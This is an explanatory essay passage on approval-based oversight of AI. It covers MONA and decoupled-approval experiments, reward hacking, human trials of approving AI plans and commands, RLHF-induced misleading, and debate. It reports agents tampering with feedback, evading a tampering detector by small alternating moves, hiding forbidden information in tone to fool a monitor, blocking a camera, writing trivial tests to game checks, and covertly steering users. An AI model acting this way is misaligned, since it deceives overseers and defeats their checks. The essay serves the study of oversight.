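| Approval of the action taken | 18%, 26% | 13.4, 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6%, 12% | 13.7, 11.9 |
| Feedback that the agent could not disturb | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row is presumably accidental, because that agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients did no worse.

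Most of the improvement came from training on immediate approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained that way didn't go looking for the blocks, though they tampered when they came across them on their way to the apples. However, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true score, and a human approver would rarely have such good judgement.

The detector had caught every episode of tampering by a separately trained agent. But when Uesato and colleagues used it as a penalty while training a new agent, that agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

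The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. An agent that makes an overnight copy and then sends the developer a glowing report on it might raise only the ratings of overnight copies, and so still benefit from tampering. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. Decoupling may also make the approver's job harder, because they have to judge actions without seeing what those actions would have led to.

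### MONA

The later method is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested on language models as well as in a simple simulated world. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step earns credit only for its own reward. The approval is far-sighted because that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, the two methods choose an action to maximise the expected value of

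$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the reward for whatever the step achieves immediately, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages only steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

In each of three tasks, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback, so that only the treatment of later rewards differed.

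**Writing tests and code.** This task resembles the example of the shop's checks. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to rate how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent scored higher on its own tests, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of good tests.

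**Deciding on loans.** The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the application. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

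The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, and the monitor rarely flagged a problem. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It called the debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh applicant, whom it was supposed to accept, very low, but wrote that expenses left an English applicant with identical finances very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance.

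This experiment shows that training can produce hidden signals, but not that the monitor caused them. Farquhar and colleagues present it as an agent learning to evade a monitor, but in one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality.

In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box. Even an agent that always blocked the camera at first stopped doing so when trained with MONA.

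In this task, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. Looking further ahead made camera-blocking more common but helped the agent finish the task when the approval was inaccurate. Even with very noisy approval, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without camera-blocking. In a real task, though, a designer wouldn't know how many steps such a trick required, so they would have to guess how far ahead the training should look.

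### What the overseer has to notice

In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, host Daniel Filan asked Lindner, a MONA researcher, why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too. A trivial test can be correct, so a rater who checked only correctness would give it full marks. MONA would then give the agent no reason to prefer nontrivial tests over trivial ones, or the reverse, and its choice would depend on its initial habits.

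Lindner answered that the rating model had probably favoured more comprehensive tests without being told to, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thought this preference made the experiment more realistic, since a person who can't fully judge a set of tests would still find ten identical ones odd. That seems fair, and the ordinary agent learned the trick despite having the same rating model. But it means MONA worked here partly because the rating model scored the first half of the trick slightly lower.

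MONA rewards the first half of a plan if the overseer likes it. Filan described an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the opening paragraph, pictures how the book will continue, and approves because it looks likely to sell, without realising that the book they are picturing is propaganda for AI. The agent can gain approval by misleading the overseer about the future, even though it is trained to optimise only one step ahead.

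MONA also does nothing to prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that such tricks are easier to catch and usually less harmful than multi-step ones, because one step gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. This depends on how much the agent can do in one step. If approving a migration plan lets the agent run all of it, a single approval could cover deleting the old database.

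Farquhar and colleagues also cannot guarantee that MONA prevents tricks that span multiple steps. Steps that each look best on their own might still add up to a trick, or the agent might have picked up goals that lead it to plan one without any reward for doing so.

MONA can also lose good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder, and they recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to produce such a move. A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer rates each action by how well the overseer would do by taking over afterwards, a perfectly trained agent will earn at least as much reward as the overseer would. But an agent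 trained in the ordinary way will typically earn even more, so MONA makes sense only where people distrust the reward.

### Why approval must not come from outcomes

An obvious way to improve an overseer's foresight is to try each step and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that they did not train further, and used the score of that copy's decision as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the copy's decision. Although no later reward counted towards the summary, the approval now carried the same information.

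An accurate enough forecast of later rewards causes the same problem. If $r^A_i$ equals the expected sum of all later rewards, then $r^I_i + r^A_i$ is what ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. In the shop example, a developer who rated the checks by predicting the migration's score would give the easy ones 1.0 and the thorough ones 0.7, so easy checks would again earn the agent more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who consults a prediction market about the loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the signal without knowing it existed.

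The overseer should predict how much a step will help with the real task, rather than how high the agent will score. In the safest option Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer asks whether the step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This option is also the most restrictive, because the overseer has to know how to finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to assume the agent will carry on, and to judge the step's usefulness without watching what the agent does next.

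Engineers have practical reasons to use outcomes anyway. *OpenReward* (2025) describes training a model that uses search tools to judge long answers. The model earned a reward for using the tools only if its final judgement was correct. When the researchers removed that condition, the model searched too much, and when they rewarded only the final judgement, it searched too little. The conditional reward worked for that task, but it makes the reward for each search depend on the outcome, which MONA rules out.

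### Learning the approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that knew the intended solution. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that program with learned approval. One small model predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to be part of the trick, and the agent's reward was the difference between the two predictions.

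| Training | Used the trick | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval from the known solution | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm what the data contain but are not an independent replication. He also built versions with noisy and deliberately wrong approval, but reported no separate rates for them.

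The agent with learned approval never used the trick, but about 88% of the time it didn't do the task either. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained this one for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have taught it the task, the trick, or neither. The result is little evidence of whether MONA stays safe with learned approval. The approval model could also have errors that a stronger agent would exploit.

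### From small tasks to working agents

When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA, they advised against using it on then-current systems, because serious reward hacking was still rare and developers could usually detect and correct it. That has begun to change. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites recent reports by leading AI companies that reward hacking occurred while they were training their production models.

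Developers still rely heavily on detection. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes a grader that gives zero reward to any attempt it confirms as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but that figure leaves out any hacks that went unnoticed. The engineers also audited attempts separately and fixed the weaknesses they found. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* notes that training against a monitor can make a model more honest or teach it to hide from the monitor. The agent that learned to nudge its blocks a little at a time had learned to hide.

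The experiments support one part of Christiano's proposal well. An agent is much less likely to learn to set up a later trick if the later reward doesn't count towards the setup. This result has a clear mathematical explanation, and it held in the apple world and in all three published MONA tasks. A further task, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents only experimented with collusion before returning to normal bidding, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

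There is much less evidence that people could supply the approval. Programs or language models gave all the ratings in these experiments, and the tasks for language models had only two steps. Those agents also learned from results, such as whether their code passed the tests, whereas Christiano's agent would rely on predicted approval alone. Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks where reward hacking was easy to produce and observe. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it doesn't show what drawbacks the remedy would have on other tasks.

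One commenter on the blog post worried that an agent trained this way to use a computer would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book", but would then see the menu and approve going back. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which he considered mostly safe.

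His argument is convincing for mistakes that soon become visible and can be undone by the agent. It is weaker for the shop's migration, where a step that looks sensible on Friday night might lose orders without anyone noticing until Monday. Another commenter asked for tests on tasks that the researchers hadn't selected for reward hacking. The team had tried more realistic settings at the start but struggled to get even ordinary reinforcement learning to work over several steps. They expected this to have become easier, but they had moved on to other work and hoped someone else would try.

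## Trials in which people judge AI plans and work

Programs and language models supplied the approval in the experiments on step-by-step training, and Williams and colleagues told their simulated users what to reward. Real approvers may be more or less careful than these stand-ins. Trials with people can help show how careful they are, but such trials cost much more, so they are smaller, and each covers only part of what an approver does.

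### Ratings before and after the work

Testing whether approval of a plan predicts its result requires carrying out the plans, including those that looked poor. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with research ideas about language models in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from human researchers and from an AI agent without knowing which were which, and had scored the agent's ideas higher. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

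For the new trial, 43 experienced researchers each carried out one of those ideas. Each researcher chose a topic, and Si and colleagues then assigned them an idea at random. The agent had produced 24 of the assigned ideas, and people had produced the other 19. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of data but could not change the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results in short papers. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

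| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work, but lower on every measure after it. Their effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas. On all four measures, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones.

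The trial established that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it gives much weaker evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the differences measured after the work was significant. The human ideas come out significantly ahead on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate piece of evidence, but four or five reviewers judged each project, and their opinions of the same project are not independent.

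The reviewers seem to have systematically overrated the agent's ideas. The optimizer's curse doesn't explain this, because it affects plans picked for their high scores. Here the assignment was random, so lucky ratings should mostly have averaged out. A company that picked the top-rated ideas would face both this bias and the optimizer's curse. It would also gain little from the ratings, since an idea's scores before and after the work were in most cases only weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, the correlation between excitement scores before and after was moderately negative.

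The fall in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. The second group of reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily once they saw the full method. They may also have been less inclined to call an idea novel when it hadn't worked. Their scores are still opinions, though better informed than those given before the work was done.

Other features of the trial could have affected the comparison. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons. Researchers given AI ideas worked about 19 hours less on average than the others, perhaps because they made less effort or because the ideas needed less work. However, reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for keeping to the original idea. Different people reviewed the ideas before and after they were carried out, but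 if the later reviewers were stricter, both sets of scores should have fallen.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so these scores don't show how good AI-generated ideas are now. But reviewers may still have trouble telling from a written plan how well it will work. The reviewers in this trial couldn't, even though they were specialists judging proposals in their own field. The developer of the online shop, who usually spends a few minutes on a migration plan, is unlikely to do better.

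### Who makes the decisions in a shared analysis

Many plans have no single right answer. A developer might reasonably prefer the overnight copy or double writing, depending on how disruptive closing would be for the shop. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such cases the agent calculates and advises while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

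Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 professional data analysts to work with Claude Code on a report for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative sold its members an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it. The board would expand it if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

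The analysts therefore had to make four decisions before they could calculate anything, and both options were defensible each time. A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise the matter itself and make the best case for it. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, lists how often the analysts chose the option that their agent favoured:

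| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those using the service, or all members | 81% |

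Together, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin would have matched the analyst's own preference half the time. Some of the 86% is therefore coincidence. To find the agent's real effect, Herdağdelen and colleagues compared how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. With a follow rate of 86%, this is roughly

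$$0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72.$$

If nobody chose an option to defy the agent, this means the coin toss determined about 72 decisions in 100. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice whatever the agent favoured, and the coin toss matched that choice half the time. With 50 participants, the estimate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83.

In 77% of the decisions, the agent argued for its option before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Analysts stated a preference first in only 38 cases. They then changed their minds in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One of these analysts spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material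 and writing a detailed plan. When the agent objected to two of the plan's choices, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

The coin also determined whether the agent argued for expanding the service or ending it, but this had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. This difference could be due to chance in a trial this small. The earlier decisions had often determined the recommendation by then, because each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Using only the agent's four coin tosses, Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

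This matters when a company decides where to require approval. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would see a sound calculation and a conclusion that follows from it. Even if every analyst had made the final decision independently, the agent would still have largely determined the outcome.

#### Did the analysts know?

Afterwards, the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had gone against it at least once, with average ratings of 71 and 73 out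 of 100.

The 15% is easy to over-interpret. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will usually give a reason, but won't necessarily say who suggested the measure. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, and they may have adopted the agent's arguments because they found them convincing, as people do with a colleague's. But a manager who reads such an explanation can't tell whether the analyst worked it out or copied it. Turner (2026) similarly concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

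#### Deference and harm

Because both options were always defensible, the trial measures deference, not harm. An analyst with no strong view may reasonably accept a suggestion from an agent that has just examined the data. Researchers who study overreliance on AI usually count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, which isn't possible when no answer is wrong.

Of the 50 analysts who used the agent, 3 made errors that invalidated their results, compared with 6 of another 11 who did the same task without AI. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But 凤凰网 reports that they had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits, and 11 people are too few for a reliable error rate. Still, this trial is not evidence that people do better work without an agent.

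*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a less encouraging result among people who all had an agent. Twenty professionals with different levels of data science skill took a test that a large American company uses in hiring, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often divided the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and so completed less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more. The results of the two trials are compatible, because an agent can reduce mistakes on average and still help least those who rarely check its work.

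Deferring to an AI system can cause trouble when many people defer to the same one, even if every option is defensible. In a further test, Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without telling it what to favour, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Fifty independent analysts would probably disagree about how to measure productivity, and a board that received several of their reports would see how much depends on that decision. If the analysts all used the same agent, their reports might agree only because they shared it.

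#### How solid the result is

The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which stops people from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, but they did so after the first 17 participants had started. The timing hardly matters for an effect as large as 72 percentage points, but it is more of a reason for caution about the smaller effects, such as the influence on the final recommendation.

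The setting limits the result more. The agent was told to take a side, whereas an ordinary agent might present both options or say it had no preference. There was only one task, its data were artificial, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The cooperative didn't exist, so a bad recommendation would harm nobody. People might resist more when they know the subject well and have to live with the consequences.

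Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest showing people each decision as it comes up and having them state their own assumptions. An agent could also give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's opinion before offering its own. Organisations could identify which decisions need independent judgement and set aside time for them. Turner recommends standing instructions that tell the agent to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

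The trial did not test any of these remedies, and it gives only weak support for having people commit to a choice first. By the reasoning above, when an agent opposed what an analyst would otherwise have chosen, the analyst chose the agent's option about 72% of the time. Among analysts who had already stated a preference, the figure was 60%. The difference is small, the 60% comes from fewer than 38 cases, and people who state a preference early may be harder to persuade anyway. Presenting the best argument for each option seems more promising, because the agent's influence came largely from arguing for only one.

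#### Advice that is meant to mislead

A separate trial did give people worse options to choose. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the experiment, which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in September 2026. They had 233 people consider everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones, such as a product that tied the buyer to a subscription. The participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, a second had secret instructions to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same instructions plus a set of established techniques for influencing people.

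The two misleading advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. If someone initially had a 20% chance of preferring it, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that chance to 56%. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for decisions about money and 20 for emotional ones.

Most people still called the misleading advisers helpful afterwards. For emotional decisions, 86.5% said so of the adviser with secret instructions, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser. For financial decisions the gap was larger, at 86.8% against 97.5%. The adviser that also used influence techniques scored lowest in both cases, possibly because people sensed something wrong when it pushed harder. A company that trained its adviser on the ratings from emotional conversations would have had almost no signal against manipulation that didn't use these techniques.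 However, participants rated the advice before experiencing its results, and someone stuck with an unwanted subscription might have answered differently a month later.

### Spotting a dangerous command

The decisions in those trials took some thought, whereas an approval gate on individual commands only requires the person to notice when a command would do obvious damage. Anthropic tested this before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. In auto mode, software reviews the agent's actions.

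Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it would measure. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the firm recorded the tester's answer.

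Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports that the software blocked 800 commands that the tester approved and allowed 6 that the tester refused, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Software blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Software allowed** | 6 | 110 |

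Requiring each command to get past both the software and a person would have stopped 943 commands in this trial (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the software alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the software caught but only 5% of those it missed. If the two kinds of mistake had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the software. They caught 6, presumably because the commands the software missed also looked more harmless to people. Afrin and Shihab described the same weakness of shared errors in groups of approval models. The trial may understate what a second check could add, because a person who saw only the few commands the software was unsure about might pay more attention than these testers did.

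The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the software's rate stayed the same. The most obvious explanation is that people stop reading after dozens of harmless commands. Part of the drop may instead be because people who approve everything without reading get through requests faster, so they may make up a larger share of those who reach the fiftieth.

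By these numbers, approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Suppose they approved ordinary commands 97% of the time, the rate at which real users of Claude Code approve permission requests. If 1 command in 100 were dangerous, the user would be interrupted for every command, and about 0.9 in 100 of the approved commands would still be dangerous.

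#### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, while a developer whose customers' orders are in the database has more reason to read carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and a developer with a deadline may be more rushed. It isn't clear whether the artificial setting raised or lowered the result, but its effect would have to be very large to close the gap between 14% and 89%.

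The comparison also counts only dangerous commands. Software that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, so a full comparison would need to show how often the developers and the software each stop harmless commands. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors software designed to block destructive and irreversible actions. It would be harder for the software to catch a command that is usually harmless but disastrous for one particular shop, such as switching off the old database while the billing program still uses it. The developer might know about the billing program when the software has no information about it.

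Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the trial in its announcement of the change that the trial supports, where it also says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more units of work.

Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI tools, commented on the announcement in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He fully accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

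Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing sensitive operations by hand is compatible with a trial in which people missed most of the danger, because reading one important plan differs from answering the fiftieth request of the afternoon. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command.

#### Giving the reviewer an assistant

A company could give its reviewers an AI assistant instead of replacing them. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises a trial of this by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. In the trial, 416 people checked an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions, some alone and some with an assistant. Every answer had a known correct verdict. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% for those using one assistant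 and 64.5% for those using another.

These averages were similar even though assistance helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. In the latter cases, people caught 36.7% of the mistakes on their own but only 20.6% with assistance. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the online shop, approving one migration that loses orders would probably do more harm than rejecting several good ones.

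### Editing a plan before it runs

A reviewer who can change a plan has more influence than one who can only accept or reject it. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. An AI agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether the user took part in planning, execution, or both.

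The agent worked well when the plan was good and the user was involved where necessary while the agent carried it out. But people placed too much trust in plans that merely seemed plausible. This fits the result for research ideas, where experts overrated proposals they had only read. It also suggests that people should stay somewhat involved after approving a plan, because a step that goes wrong can reveal a problem that wasn't visible in the plan. The simulation involved no real money or travel, so we can't tell from it how carefully people would check a payment from their own account.

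### Training on what people approve

In all these trials, the AI system stayed the same while people judged it. Training a system on human approval could make judging it harder over time, by teaching it which mistakes people overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reports an early test of this with human evaluators.

The researchers trained language models to answer questions about a long passage and defend their answers, and to write programs. People then had a few minutes to judge whether each result was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. After RLHF, people approved more of the results, but the results were not correspondingly more correct. The evaluators' false-positive rate, the share of wrong results they accepted, rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.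 Judged by approval rate alone, the models would have seemed to improve, as in the example of the shop's developer who came to approve more flawed drafts.

The researchers also trained the models for correctness, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, this training did nothing to improve the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. Approval had risen in the earlier training with little real improvement, so it was a poor guide to correctness in both cases. The comparison also suggests that the original reward caused the misleading answers, since reinforcement learning with a different reward had fewer such effects.

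The models were small, and the evaluators had little time and had not written the passages or programs. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors. The experiment is best read as showing that training on human approval can make people worse at judging the work they approve, and its percentages should not be applied to current systems.

### When approval is close to the goal

In each of these cases, approval was a proxy for another goal, such as a correct program or a successful experiment. Approval is much closer to the goal itself when a plan is meant mainly to win people's agreement. One example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built it to help small groups write a joint statement on a divisive political question.

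Each member of the group first writes an opinion. A language model then drafts several candidate statements, and an approval model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way. This is best-of-n selection, with a separate prediction for each person instead of one score for everybody.

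The 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together after the discussions. The successful statements included dissenting opinions while reflecting the majority's position. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

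Selecting for approval is easier to defend here because the members can read the whole statement, and asking whether they endorse it directly tests whether the system has achieved its purpose. If an approval model predicts their rankings badly, they will reject the statements it produces, so the mistake will be clear within minutes, without waiting for a migration to fail.

A group can still endorse a statement that differs from what it wanted. A vague statement may win because everyone can read their own opinion into it, and a popular one may rest on a factual error that nobody in the group noticed. The members may have moved towards a shared view because they learned from each other's arguments, or because they adopted a well-written position, much as the analysts adopted their agent's.

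## Evidence on making AI systems compete for approval

The analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial heard one agent argue for one option, and they usually took it. A second agent with a reason to disagree might have told them what the first one left out. The online shop's developer could also use two agents. One would propose the overnight copy, and the other would be rewarded for finding flaws in it, such as the billing program that still writes to the old database. The developer would then only need to recognise the flaw when the second agent points it out, rather than find it alone.

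### Proposers, critics and the risk of collusion

Eric Drexler wants to divide work among many AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people who picture a very capable AI as a single mind with its own goals are borrowing an idealised model of human decision makers. In what he later called an *open agency*, some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose. He contrasts this with relying on "opaque, unitary agents".

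One objection is that the systems might collude. The proposers could write a harmful plan and the critics could keep quiet about it. Even systems with different goals would have a reason to stay silent if each valued its share of the plan's gains more than the reward for exposing it. Very capable systems might not need to communicate, because each could predict that the others would cooperate.

Drexler stresses that his argument sets no limit on how intelligent the systems are, so this reply can't defeat it simply by assuming great intelligence. He argues that collusion requires conditions that designers can make hard to meet. They can use many systems, train them differently, restrict communication between them, and reward some of them for finding fault with the rest. He also thinks that ruling out the whole approach requires something close to a theorem, and that remarks about how clever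 the systems would be fall well short of one.

Using more systems helps his case only if the systems differ. Suppose each of 20 critics has a 90% chance of hiding a certain flaw. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hide it is only 12%. If they are copies of one model and all decide alike, the chance is 90%, the same as with a single critic.

One commenter found Drexler convincing about large groups but still expected collusion in a contest between just two highly capable systems. The commenter also liked designs in which an AI system suggests where to search for an answer and a simple program checks any answer found. A dishonest system could slow the search but could not get a wrong answer accepted. This design only partly suits a database migration, because a program can count the orders but can't check whether closing the shop overnight was a good idea.

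### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in *AI safety via debate*, in the hope that rival agents would expose each other. Two agents see a question and each give an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper says that whether this is true in a given setting is a question for experiment.

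"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then says the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better. Bob answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she gives up and Bob wins.

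A judge who stopped the debate after the remark about passports would have confidently made the wrong choice, so the debate has to continue until one side has nothing to add. It can still be short, because the agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything there is to say about beaches and weather. An agent that changes its answer loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a good enough counter to Alaska.

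Debate can also settle claims that are too large for the judge to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 0 to 15, when there are six, and the judge only has time to test one number. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says four in the lower half and three in the upper. Bob knows the only primes in the upper half are 11 and 13, so he challenges that part. Alice divides it again, into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15. After two more divisions, Alice has to claim that 12, 14 or 15 is prime, and the judge can see that she is wrong. Four divisions are enough for 16 numbers, and 20 are enough for a million.

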